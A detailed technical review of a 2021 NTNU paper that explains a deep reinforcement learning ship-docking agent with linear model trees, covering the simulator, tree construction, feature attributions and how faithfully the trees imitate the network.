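# Explaining a ship-docking agent with linear model trees: the 2021 paper by Gjærum, Strümke, Alsos and Lekkas

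## The docking agent and why its authors wanted to explain it

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021) is a paper on explainable artificial intelligence, a field that aims to make the decisions of complex AI models understandable to people. Its authors are Vilde Gjærum, Inga Strümke, Ole Andreas Alsos and Anastasios Lekkas, all of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. They studied a neural network that steers a simulated ship to its berth. Nobody can tell from the network's inner workings why it chooses particular thruster settings, so the authors trained a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network in order to explain it. They used a linear model tree, which is a decision tree that splits the possible situations into regions and fits a linear function in each. The function's coefficients give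 a measure of how much each input, such as the distance to the quay, contributed to each thruster command.

Gjærum and colleagues claim three contributions: a way of building the tree that is faster and more accurate than their earlier method, a comparison of two kinds of potential user (the agent's developer and the seafarer supervising it), and a separate display for each. Gjærum and Lekkas conceived the idea. Gjærum wrote the software, ran the simulations, and worked out the two users and their displays with Alsos. Alsos was in NTNU's design department, and the other three were in engineering cybernetics. The Research Council of Norway funded the work through the EXAIGON project. The paper became the third of five in Gjærum's doctoral thesis (2023), which Lekkas and Strümke supervised.

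### The docking task

Docking is moving a ship from open water to a fixed spot along the quay, called the berthing point. In the approach phase, the ship moves from open sea into confined waters. In the berthing phase, it manoeuvres until it lies next to the berthing point, and in the mooring phase, the crew ties it up. The agent in the paper handles the approach and berthing phases.

Low speed makes docking hard. Disturbances such as wind and current push a slow ship around more than a fast one, and a docking ship is slow when it is closest to things it could hit. Most traditional control methods also need an accurate mathematical model of the ship and its surroundings, which is difficult to get for these conditions.

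The simulated ship has two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which can turn to push in different directions, and a tunnel thruster at the bow, which only pushes sideways. At each step the network receives nine numbers that describe the ship's state and returns five commands. Gjærum and colleagues give the ranges below.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | |
| x̃, ỹ | distance to the berthing point, along and across the ship |
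| ψ̃ | difference between the ship's heading and the heading it should have at the berth |
| u, v, r | forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn |
| l | whether the ship has touched an obstacle (yes or no) |
| d_obs, ψ̃_obs | distance and direction to the nearest point of the nearest obstacle |
| **Commands** | |
| f₁, f₂ | force of each azimuth thruster, from −70 to 100 kilonewtons |
| α₁, α₂ | angle of each azimuth thruster, from −90 to 90 degrees |
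| f₃ | force of the tunnel thruster, from −50 to 50 kilonewtons |

The distances x̃ and ỹ are measured along the ship's own axes, which turn with it, so they do not correspond to north and east. Some of the inputs are redundant in principle, since a network could compute much of what it needs from position and velocity alone. The more direct inputs are included because they make training quicker and more stable.

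In the simulator, the five commands affect the ship only through the thrusters' total forward push, Σ fᵢ cos αᵢ, total sideways push, Σ fᵢ sin αᵢ, and total turning moment. Many different settings therefore move the ship in the same way, and the angle of a thruster that produces no force has no effect. Controlling the thrusters directly gives the agent more freedom to find new strategies, but Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the agent harder to explain, because it is hard to tell from a single command where the ship is meant to go.

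The simulator leaves out much of what makes real docking difficult. It contains one harbour, modelled on Trondheim's. The ship is a rigid body that can move forwards and sideways and rotate. As the authors describe it, the ship model has no external forces, so the disturbances they cite as a main difficulty never act on the ship. The training also ignores COLREG, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and any harbour speed limits. The simulation is stricter than real life in counting any contact with the harbour as a failure, whereas a real ship may bump the quay gently as it berths. The simulated hull is also 10% larger than the ship, as a safety margin.

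All this limits what we can conclude about real ships from the agent's success. It matters less for whether a tree can explain the network, although a policy trained in calm water may well be easier to imitate than one trained in gusty wind.

### How the network learned to dock

Both the network and the simulator come from Ella-Lovise Rørvik's 2020 master's thesis at NTNU, *Automatic Docking of an Autonomous Surface Vessel*. Rørvik used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The network receives the state and returns commands, the simulator simulates the ship's motion for one time step, and a reward function written by the programmer scores the result. Training adjusts the network so that its commands earn a higher total reward over time. The policy is the rule that maps states to commands, and the docking agent is the ship together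 with its policy. The method is attractive for tasks like docking because it needs no mathematical model of the ship.

Rørvik trained the agent in stages. It first learned to reach a nearby point and stay there, then to berth from close by, and then to get near the berth from outside the harbour. This gave the network a head start on the full task of berthing from up to 400 metres away. Training took about 6 million interactions, each consisting of a state, an action and a reward. An attempt lasted at most 2,500 interactions, so there were at least 2,400 attempts, and probably many more, since early attempts tend to end in a collision before reaching that limit.

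The reward for the full task is the sum of four parts. The first grows as the ship gets closer to the berthing point. The second rewards the right heading, but only once the ship is near. The third penalizes coming close to obstacles and subtracts 600 points for touching one. The distance part is at most 2.5 points per step, so a single touch cancels the distance reward from 240 steps in the perfect position. Because the berth lies right beside the quay, which counts as an obstacle, the penalty also made the agent stay away from both. The fourth part fixes this by rewarding any reduction in the distance to the berth.

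The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at the AI company OpenAI. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and updating the policy on what it has collected. The danger is that one batch of experience changes the policy too much and ruins it. PPO guards against this with a ratio ρ, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It also uses an estimate A of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. The algorithm then maximises the average of

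min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. The docking agent used ε = 0.2. If an action turned out well, training gains nothing further once that action is 20% more likely than before, and the same holds in reverse for actions that turned out badly.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much this matters on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2 the average was 0.82. With no limit on the updates it was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task. (In their prose Gjærum and colleagues describe PPO as adding a penalty for large updates, which is a different variant. Their list of settings includes a clipping range, so the agent most likely used the clipped one.)

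The trained network has two hidden layers of 400 neurons each. It usually docks the ship, but in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (European Control Conference, 2021), Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas showed a run in which the agent hits the harbour. They suggested that the agent may never have found a good strategy for that area, or that the starting position may have been hopeless, for instance because the ship began with too much speed towards the quay.

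### Why the network is a black box

With nine inputs, two layers of 400 neurons and five outputs, the network contains roughly 166,000 adjustable numbers. Anyone with the file can inspect them, but no single number corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as "slow down near the quay". Researchers call a model a black box when it is too complex for people to understand how it produces its outputs. Gjærum points out that people may distrust a black box that works well, or put too much trust in one that does not deserve it. It is also hard to find a black box's weak spots, or to check that it follows laws and regulations.

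Some models, such as a short linear formula, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. Other models need post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model, while a model-specific method relies on the internals of a particular kind. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the agent chose a thruster setting at a given moment, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Some explanations fall in between and cover groups of similar decisions. Many methods express explanations as feature attributions, which are numerical measures of how much each input contributed to an output.

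The linear model tree is a post-hoc, model-agnostic method that gives local attributions. In theory the whole tree is also a global explanation, since it approximates the network everywhere, but Gjærum and colleagues concede that this stops being very useful in practice as the tree grows.

### Why not use an existing method?

Two post-hoc, model-agnostic methods were already widely used. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

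*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that divides the credit for one output among the inputs according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each input's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas complain mainly about speed. An explanation meant to help someone supervise a moving ship has to arrive while the ship is still in the situation it explains. They call SHAP very computationally demanding but give no timings. Lundberg and Lee themselves describe the exact calculation as challenging and offer an approximation, Kernel SHAP. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues reported under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and about 10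 minutes for an image-recognition network. Neither figure applies directly to the docking network, which is tiny compared with an image network. Nine inputs also allow only 512 combinations of known and unknown values, so the number of combinations is probably not what makes SHAP slow here. More of the time goes to running the network on many sample states for each explanation and starting over at the next time step.

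The other objections concern whether the explanations are right. LIME and SHAP both alter the inputs and observe how the output changes, and some of the altered states may be ones that no ship would ever be in. The network was not trained on such states, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it behaves in a real docking. SHAP also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which is often false for robots. For example, a ship's distance to the quay shrinks as it nears its berth. This last objection applies only to SHAP as people commonly compute it, because Lundberg and Lee present independence as an optional simplification. Without it, however, the calculation is harder, which makes the speed problem worse.

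Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees to a docking agent trained with PPO. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, later cited that comparison as evidence that methods which build a new local model for every explanation are often too slow for live use. They added that a method for robots must also handle large datasets and continuous inputs and outputs, such as thruster forces.

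Building the linear model tree is slow, but Gjærum and colleagues do it only once, in advance, from records of what the network did in many simulated dockings. While the ship is moving, the tree runs alongside the network and only has to find the region that matches the ship's current state and read the attributions off the linear functions stored there.

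## How the tree is built and how explanations are read from it

### A line in every leaf

A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Each branch node compares one input with a threshold, such as whether the ship is less than 50 metres from the berth, and the answer determines which branch to follow. The path ends in a leaf, which stands for the region of all states that give the same answers. In an ordinary regression tree each leaf holds one number, which is the prediction for every state in its region. A leaf of a linear model tree holds a linear function instead:

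f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + c

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are their coefficients and c is a constant. There are eight inputs instead of nine because Gjærum and colleagues leave out l, the record of contact with obstacles, which mattered only during training.

The V-shaped function y = |x|, for x between −1 and 1, shows how splits improve the fit. The best single straight line is flat, at y = ½, because the two halves of the V slope in opposite directions and cancel out. Its largest error is ½, and its mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Splitting the range at x = 0 lets two lines fit the V exactly: y = −x on the left and y = x on the right. A tree with a constant in each leaf can only approximate the V in steps, and even with four equal steps its mean squared error is 1/48, or about 0.02. The docking network's output is curved, so a linear model tree can't match it perfectly,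 but more leaves allow a closer fit.

### Growing the tree

The tree learns from records of the network at work: the states it encountered in simulated dockings from 800 starting points, and the commands it gave in each. The aim is to minimise the squared difference between the tree's commands and the network's. Finding the best possible decision tree for a set of data is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Gjærum and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking split at each step and never goes back on it:

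1. Start with a single leaf that contains all the data, and fit its linear functions by ordinary least squares, the standard method for finding the coefficients with the smallest squared error.
2. For each leaf, try out splits on each input at a range of thresholds. Fit new functions on both sides of each split, and keep the input and threshold that give the lowest loss, meaning the lowest mean squared error against the network's commands.
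3. Choose one leaf, split it, and search for the best splits of the two new leaves.
4. Stop when the tree reaches its maximum number of leaves, or when no allowed split remains. A split must lower the overall loss and leave a minimum number of records on each side.

Trying a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values would take too long with this much data, so the algorithm uses an evenly spaced grid. For an input with N grid steps, threshold number n is

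tₙ = min + (n + r)(max − min)/N,

where r is a random number within ±2%. If the distance to the berth ran from 0 to 400 metres and N were 20, the thresholds would be 20 metres apart, and the formula would move each of them by at most 40 centimetres. The grid is sensitive to outliers: one stray record at 800 metres would double the spacing.

The algorithm includes some randomness because a greedy search can miss a good split that comes after a bad one. Suppose the right output is +1 when an even number of three inputs are negative, and −1 otherwise. Splitting on any one input gains nothing, since a linear model fits each half as badly as the whole, yet splitting on all three in turn solves the problem exactly. With randomness, each run gives a different tree, so the authors can build several in parallel and keep the best. But the random variations are so small that they probably matter only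 when two choices are almost tied, and they would not help in this example.

The published rule for choosing which leaf to split next appears to contain a mistake. It picks the leaf with the largest value of

(1 + r)(loss of left side + loss of right side),

which omits the loss before the split. Imagine that splitting leaf A would cut its total squared error from 10 to 9, and splitting leaf B would cut it from 8 to 1. Splitting B is clearly better, but the printed formula picks A, because 9 is more than 1. In the text of their earlier conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues say that the improvement in loss decides the choice, although the formula printed there has the same gap. Both formulas also add two averages without weighting them by the number of records on each side. They are probably shorthand for what the program does, but anyone rebuilding the method should follow the text.

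Gjærum and colleagues limit the number of leaves in the tree, whereas many tree-building programs limit its depth, meaning the number of questions between the top and a leaf. They expected the network's behaviour to be more intricate near the berth than in open water, and a limit on leaves allows the tree to grow deep in one place and stay shallow in another. Their most accurate tree reaches depth 12 with 312 leaves, while a tree with every leaf at that depth would have 4,096.

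Gjærum et al. built one tree with five linear functions in each leaf, one for each command the network gives, mainly because this is simpler and much faster than building five trees. The algorithm scores each split by its average loss over the five commands, which are first put on a common scale so that kilonewtons and degrees count equally. The drawback is that all five commands must share the same regions, even where different borders would suit one of them better.

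### Ordered feature splitting

The algorithm was very sensitive to its data, so in the conference paper the researchers rebuilt the tree repeatedly. They fitted a tree to randomly sampled states, used it to steer the simulated ship, collected more data from the failed attempts, and fitted a new tree to the enlarged set. After ten rounds, they kept the ninth tree, which did best on separate data. The process was slow and produced a very large tree.

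The 2021 journal paper replaces these rounds with ordered feature splitting (OFS), in which the algorithm searches the inputs in three groups:

1. position and heading relative to the berth (x̃, ỹ, ψ̃)
2. distance and direction to the nearest obstacle (d_obs, ψ̃_obs)
3. forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn (u, v, r)

If any input in group 1 gives an allowed split, the algorithm takes it. If none does, it tries the obstacles, and then the velocities. It therefore takes a modest split on position even when a split on speed would be much better. Gjærum and colleagues chose this order to match the logic of guidance systems, the part of a ship's control system that works out where the ship should go.

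They timed both versions of the algorithm on small trees:

| Leaves | Without ordering | With ordering | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.75 s | 52.75 s | 29% |
| 50 | 171.45 s | 117.91 s | 31% |

The algorithm saves time by trying fewer splits. If group 1 always supplied a split, the search would cover three inputs instead of eight and should save more than half the time. The actual saving is smaller, so either the algorithm often had to move on to the other groups or much of the time is spent on something else. The authors also no longer needed repeated rounds of sampling and building, which may be the larger saving, but the table leaves it out.

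OFS also made the trees smaller and more accurate, which is more surprising because restricting the search cannot improve any single split on the training data. The unrestricted search could have chosen the same split. The benefit must come from better splits further down or from a tree that is more accurate on new states. Either is plausible for a greedy method, but Gjærum and colleagues do not test which. They also admit that they did not choose the order systematically and say that several alternatives should be tried. Their experiment compares one order with no order, so it does not show whether the benefit comes from putting position first.

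Gjærum et al. add that the ordered tree is easier to read because it places similar inputs close together. This is partly true, but the x̃ and ỹ axes turn with the ship, so the reader must also know the heading to tell which part of the harbour a branch such as "x̃ below 50 metres" covers.

In a 2023 *Neurocomputing* paper, Gjærum, Strümke, Løver, Miller and Lekkas compared ways to build model trees for robots. They again found that a hierarchy among the inputs made trees more accurate and faster to build. They also found that a tree must predict several outputs together to capture how they depend on one another, which supports the choice of one tree over five. The paper is part of Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, in which Gjærum also concludes that domain knowledge improves both accuracy and building time.

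Pruning a tree, or cutting back its branches after it has grown, can also improve it. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested this on a related kind of tree that imitates an agent's Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Pruning brought the tree's estimates closer to the agent's. Limiting growth in advance, which the docking trees rely on, had mixed or negligible effects.

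### Reading attributions from a leaf

In the leaf that matches the ship's current state, each input contributes its coefficient times its value to a command. The attribution is that contribution as a share of the total:

I = wx / Σ|wx|

Each input's attribution is its contribution divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of all eight inputs. Suppose only three inputs contribute to the tunnel thruster's force: sideways distance (0.4), sideways speed (−0.3) and rate of turn (0.2). Their absolute values sum to 0.9, so the attributions are 44%, −33% and 22%. Sideways distance matters most and raises the command, while sideways speed lowers it. Five commands and eight inputs give 40 attributions at every time step.

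The shares don't show the absolute size of the contributions. Contributions of 0.004, −0.003 and 0.002 would give the same three percentages, even though the inputs would have almost no effect on the thruster. When a thruster's force is zero, its angle doesn't affect the ship, so the attributions for that angle don't explain any of the ship's behavior.

The formula also ignores the constant c. If c were 0.5 in the example, the command would be 0.8, and the explanation would omit the term that contributes most of it. In a leaf where all the coefficients are zero, the tree predicts a constant and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The authors acknowledge that such a region has no explanation.

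Gjærum and colleagues also acknowledge that the attributions ignore the path through the tree. For example, a tree might split on whether the quay is within 20 metres and, if it is, lead to a leaf whose functions depend only on speed. Distance to the quay would then have zero attribution, even though it is the reason the ship behaves differently there. Adding the path to the explanation is hard because even a tree that cannot be simplified may contain irrelevant splits. Attributions can also jump when the ship crosses from one region to another. In a docking run from the conference paper, the attributions changed quickly and were least decisive for about 500 steps in the middle.

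### The problem of where zero lies

Another weakness follows from the formula, though the authors do not discuss it. An attribution depends on where its input's zero is set, though not on the input's units, because the coefficient changes to compensate for a change of units. Suppose the tree commands 0.1 kilonewtons of force for every metre between the ship and its berth. If the ship's position is instead measured from a buoy 400 metres out along the same line, the rule becomes 40 kilonewtons minus 0.1 for every metre from the buoy, and the ship behaves exactly as before. But when the ship is at the berth, position contributes nothing under the original description and −40 kilonewtons under the new one.

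The docking agent's inputs x̃ and ỹ are distances to the berth, so they are zero at the berth. Their attributions must vanish there whatever the network has learned, provided the tree receives the inputs as the paper defines them. (If the program shifts the inputs before fitting the tree, which the paper does not mention, the problem would appear somewhere else.)

This undermines one of the conference paper's interpretations. In the run mentioned above, the ship reached its berth at around step 750. From then on, the tree attributed every command mostly to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The paper concludes that this explanation was correct. It notes that obstacle distance, obstacle direction and rate of turn were changing the most while x̃ and ỹ hardly changed, and argues that because feed-forward neural networks are "one-to-one", the changing inputs must have been causing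 the changes in the commands.

The network is not one-to-one, because a continuous function from nine inputs to five outputs must give the same output for some different inputs. Gjærum et al. may have meant only that the same input always gives the same output, which is true and does imply that the commands can't change unless the inputs do. But the formula multiplies each coefficient by the input's current value, not by how much the input has changed. When a ship is at its berth, its speed and its distance to the berth are close to zero. The quay is still a certain distance away in a certain direction, so the obstacle inputs get most of the attribution. Rate of turn was among the inputs that changed the most but not among those with the highest attributions, as we would expect if it was hovering around zero.

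The same problem affects the start of the run. Position and heading relative to the berth had the highest attributions for roughly the first 250 steps, and the authors took this to mean that the network relied on them most. They may well be right, but the distances are also largest then, so the formula would tend to give this result even if the network responded to distance in the same way throughout.

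Many of the inputs also overlap. Beside a straight quay, the sideways distance to the berth and the distance to the nearest obstacle rise and fall together. Least squares can then put the weight on either one, or divide it between them, and fit the data almost equally well. Small changes in the data can shift credit from one to the other without changing the commands much. Gjærum and colleagues criticise SHAP for assuming that inputs are independent, but dependent inputs cause problems for their own method too.

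### How transparent is the tree?

Gjærum and colleagues call it an oversimplification to say, as people often do, that anyone can read a decision tree. They distinguish three kinds of transparency. A model has simulatable transparency if a person can understand it as a whole, including what its inputs and outputs mean. It has decomposable transparency if a person can understand each part, and algorithmic transparency if people can analyse it with mathematical tools.

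Linear model trees always have the last two kinds, as long as each branch tests a single input. Some trees test combinations of inputs, but Gjærum and colleagues rejected these as harder to read and slower to build. A tree is also simulatable if it is small enough, but they concede that all of theirs are too big. Each leaf contains five functions with nine numbers each, so a tree with 312 leaves contains 14,040 numbers besides its thresholds. That is about a twelfth as many as the network has, but still far more than anyone can keep in mind. Since none of their trees is simulatable, they conclude that accuracy alone should decide which one to use.

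Algorithmic transparency is a weaker advantage for the tree than it may seem. The docking network's hidden neurons use a function made of two straight pieces, so up to its final step the network also applies a different linear function in each region of its inputs. But the tree has far fewer regions, and people can describe their borders using single inputs such as distance and speed.

### Comparison with SHAP and LIME

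If different methods gave similar attributions for the same decisions, that would be some evidence that the attributions reflect the network and not the quirks of one method. The docking agent is a good case for this comparison, and *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* discusses how well each of the three methods suits the agent.

Carbone compared model trees with SHAP more directly in an NTNU master's thesis that Lekkas supervised, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020). That agent followed a path instead of docking, and had learned with a different algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient. Carbone found that the tree's attributions "appear comparable" to SHAP's. Deeper trees imitated the agent better but were less transparent. The tree steered slightly worse than the agent, but Carbone suggested that the tree could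 replace it if an expert was satisfied with the tree's behaviour.

This is encouraging, but it may not hold for docking. For a linear function with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee showed that an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its current value and its average. SHAP therefore measures each input from its average, while the tree's formula measures it from zero. In path following, the inputs are typically deviations from the path, which average about zero, so the two methods should largely agree. In docking, the distance to the berth starts at up to 400 metres, and its average is well above zero. When the ship is at its berth, the tree's formula would give distance no credit because it is zero, but SHAP could give it a large share because it is far below average.

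## How faithfully the tree copies the network

The attributions come from the tree's coefficients, but the network steers the ship. Suppose the network sets the tunnel thruster to 30 kilonewtons and the tree, given the same state, computes 5. The attributions then explain the tree's 5 but not the network's 30. An attribution is evidence about the network only where the two models agree. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, calls this agreement fidelity, the extent to which a model accurately imitates a black box. The black box's output counts as the right answer even when it is a bad decision.

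The tree's outputs must agree with the network's, but agreement is not enough to show that the tree explains the network faithfully. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The docking agent's inputs overlap, so the tree could likewise match the network while relying on different inputs.

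A tree can also match the network's outputs closely and still give inaccurate attributions, because attributions depend on slopes. The curve y = x + 0.01 sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. A leaf containing y = x would copy the curve's values almost perfectly and still misstate how strongly y responds to x at most points. The docking network is probably much smoother than this, but Gjærum and colleagues compare only outputs and behaviour, so we don't know how well the slopes match.

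### Errors in the commands

Gjærum and colleagues found 1,000 starting points and recorded the network docking from each. They used the runs from 800 of them to build the trees, 50 for validation and 150 for testing. They compared the trees with the network in four ways: the average error in the commands, the forces on the ship, the ship's path when the tree steers, and the reward the tree earns. The paper gives overall figures only for the first comparison and shows plots of a few episodes for the other three.

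The table shows the mean absolute error for each command, with the error as a percentage of the command's range in brackets. The last column comes from the earlier conference paper.

| Command | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered | 467 leaves, unordered | 681 leaves, conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (kN) | 4.57 (2.7%) | 3.55 (2.1%) | 11.85 (7.0%) | 15.84 (9.3%) |
| f₂ (kN) | 4.02 (2.4%) | 3.33 (2.0%) | 9.04 (5.3%) | 14.23 (8.4%) |
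| α₁ (degrees) | 3.43 (1.9%) | 2.46 (1.4%) | 7.90 (4.4%) | 16.61 (9.2%) |
| α₂ (degrees) | 4.81 (2.7%) | 3.66 (2.0%) | 14.09 (7.8%) | 13.75 (7.6%) |
| f₃ (kN) | 1.77 (1.8%) | 1.30 (1.3%) | 3.84 (3.8%) | 9.08 (9.1%) |

(The percentages here follow from the absolute errors. The paper prints 2.15% for α₂ in the 312-leaf tree, apparently because someone divided by the 170-kilonewton range of a thruster's force instead of the 180-degree range of its angle.)

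On average, the 312-leaf tree is off by 1.3 to 2.1% of the range. This is a good result, but the errors vary widely. Their standard deviations are 2.1 to 2.8 times as large as their means, whereas the ratio would be about 1.25 if the errors followed a bell curve around zero. The higher ratio suggests that the tree is usually very close and occasionally far off. For example, a tree that missed f₁ by 1 kilonewton on 88% of steps and by 22 kilonewtons on the other 12% would have almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation. The real distribution may look different, but the paper doesn't report when the large misses happen, which would matter to someone relying on the explanations. In the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues found that the older tree's largest errors usually came early in the run, far from the harbour, where its commands followed the network's but with some noise.

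Comparing the new trees with the older 681-leaf tree makes them look better than a fair comparison would. The researchers tested the older tree on 1,000 episodes from random starting points and stopped each episode at step 800. By then most ships had arrived and were cycling through the same few states, where the tree copied the network well, so including later steps would have made it look more accurate. The journal paper mentions no such cut-off. If its episodes ran to the full 2,500 steps, most of the test data would come from ships already at the berth. The older tree had also learned from different data, gathered over repeated rounds of sampling.

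The 467-leaf tree is a better control, since it comes from the same paper as the ordered trees and uses the same data. The 312-leaf tree has 63 to 74% less error than this control, depending on the command, with a third fewer leaves. Even the 100-leaf tree has less than half the control's error on every command. Going from 100 to 312 leaves cuts the error by only 17 to 28%. However, Gjærum and colleagues show their two best ordered trees next to a single unordered one, although they report that ordering gave consistently better results.

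The unordered tree also beats the 681-leaf tree on four of the five commands, despite being smaller and having no ordering either. Some of the progress since the conference paper therefore probably comes from the change in data and testing, and not from ordered feature splitting. (The journal paper also prints improvements in standard deviation over the 681-leaf tree, but four of the five don't match the figures in the conference paper.)

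### What an error does to the ship

The effect of an error in a thruster's angle depends on how much force the thruster is producing. A thruster pushing with 50 kilonewtons at an angle of 10 degrees produces 50 × sin 10° = 8.7 kilonewtons of sideways force. At 20 degrees, the sideways force rises to 17.1 kilonewtons, while the forward force falls only from 49.2 to 47.0. If the thruster is producing no force, the same 10-degree error changes nothing. Small errors in several commands can also add up to a large error in the total force.

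Gjærum and colleagues therefore calculated the total forward force, sideways force and turning moment that each model's commands would produce, and plotted them for two episodes in which the network steered. The tree's forces did not follow the network's perfectly and sometimes jumped when the ship crossed into another leaf's region, but the authors describe the behaviour as very similar. Of the four tests, this one is closest to how the tree would work on board, where it would receive the states that the network steers the ship into. An average error over all 150 test runs would make the test much more informative.

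A match in total force between the tree and the network also doesn't validate the attributions, because each attribution explains a single command. If the tree produced the same total force with different thruster settings, the ship would move the same way, but the attributions would explain settings that the network didn't output.

### Letting the tree steer

Gjærum and colleagues also let the trees steer the ship, because a good enough copy should be able to replicate the network's behaviour. This is a harder test than comparing the trees' commands with the network's, because errors accumulate. A slightly wrong command takes the ship off the network's course and into states that are rarer in the training data, where the tree's next command is likely to be worse.

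The paper shows runs from two difficult starting points. From the first, the ship has to back up and then straighten its heading while controlling its forward and sideways speed. From the second, it doesn't have to turn, but its path runs close to the edge of the harbour. The network docks successfully from both. It is unclear how the trees did, because the paper's text and captions conflict. According to the text, the 100-leaf and 312-leaf trees complete the first run and the 467-leaf tree hits the harbour near the end, but the captions report that all three trees fail from both starting points. This contradiction is in both the preprint and the published version.

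The 312-leaf tree can dock at least some of the time, since the paper shows two successful runs. But the paper gives no success rate over the 150 test starts, which would have been the obvious measure of how reliably the tree docks. The conference paper reports that the 681-leaf tree failed "approximately 3% more often" than the network. Without the network's own failure rate, we can't tell whether this means three more failures per hundred attempts or a much smaller difference. When only the tree failed, it typically took nearly the same path as the network but touched the harbour. Gjærum and colleagues argue that the tree's explanations are still useful in such cases, which seems right. The tree and the network differed most when the network failed, and they suggest that a large difference between the two could trigger an alarm.

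Comparing the tree's rewards with the network's adds little evidence about fidelity, because a tree could earn the full reward by a different route and still be a poor explanation of the network. The tree learns nothing about the reward function, but if it behaves like the network, it should earn about the same reward. In one episode the two took similar paths and earned similar rewards. In another they took different paths to the berth, and the network earned more.

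Conversely, a tree can predict well but steer badly. Green and Sheppard, whose trees imitate agents' reward estimates, found an example in Cart Pole, a simulated task where the aim is to keep a pole balanced on a cart for up to 500 steps. They trained two agents that both got the maximum score, but one was more robust to noise. The fully pruned tree for the less robust agent had a median error of 1.13 and scored 15, worse than the 21 for acting at random. The equivalent tree for the more robust agent had a slightly larger error, 1.34, but scored 75. Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees pushed the cart into states for which the less robust agent had never learned a good policy. The docking network trained without wind or current, so it may have a similar weakness, but nobody has reported testing this.

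### Should the tree practise during training?

Gjærum and colleagues say that ordered feature splitting made their repeated rounds of sampling and tree-building unnecessary. The final trees learn only from the network's own dockings. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, give reasons to doubt that such data are enough. They note that a successful agent spends most of its time in a few states, such as those where a pole is balanced upright, so these dominate the data. It also avoids bad situations, so the data contain no examples of recovering from them. Both problems apply to a ship that sits at its berth for much of an episode and rarely comes close to a wall.

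They compared three ways of collecting 30,000 training examples:

- recording the trained network's own episodes
- asking the network what it would do in randomly chosen states
- letting the current best tree act, asking the network what it would have done in the states the tree reached, and training again on the enlarged data

The third, iterative method did best. With oblique trees, whose splits test weighted sums of several inputs, it was the only method to solve all seven control tasks at a depth of 10 or less. The smallest depths that solved each task add up to 18 for the iterative method, compared with at least 37 and 35 for the methods that used the network's own episodes and random states, respectively.

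Engelhardt and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from iteration for trees that split on one input at a time, as the docking trees do, so their results contradict Gjærum and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The totals were at least 35 with iteration and at least 38 without, and the whole difference came from one task. Iteration also took about ten times as long. The trees Engelhardt and colleagues tested had constant outputs in the leaves, so neither result carries over exactly to linear model trees.

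A tree that only runs alongside the network needs to be accurate in the states the network visits, so the network's own dockings are the natural data to use. A tree that steers the ship must also be able to recover from its own mistakes. Gjærum and colleagues may be right to drop the extra rounds for explanation, but the failed runs suggest that a tree used for control would need those rounds or something like them. The researchers don't report trying ordered splitting and iterative sampling together.

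### Could a tree replace the network?

Gjærum and colleagues remark that a tree that steered as well as the network could replace it. The attributions would then be certain to be correct, because they would describe the model steering the ship. The researchers concede that their trees aren't good enough yet. The master's thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* had raised the same possibility for a path-following agent.

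Rudin would go further and drop the network from the start. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't trust it because they don't know which explanations are wrong. People looking for faults also have to check two models instead of one. Rudin argues that people don't generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, especially when the inputs are structured and meaningful. For example, when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

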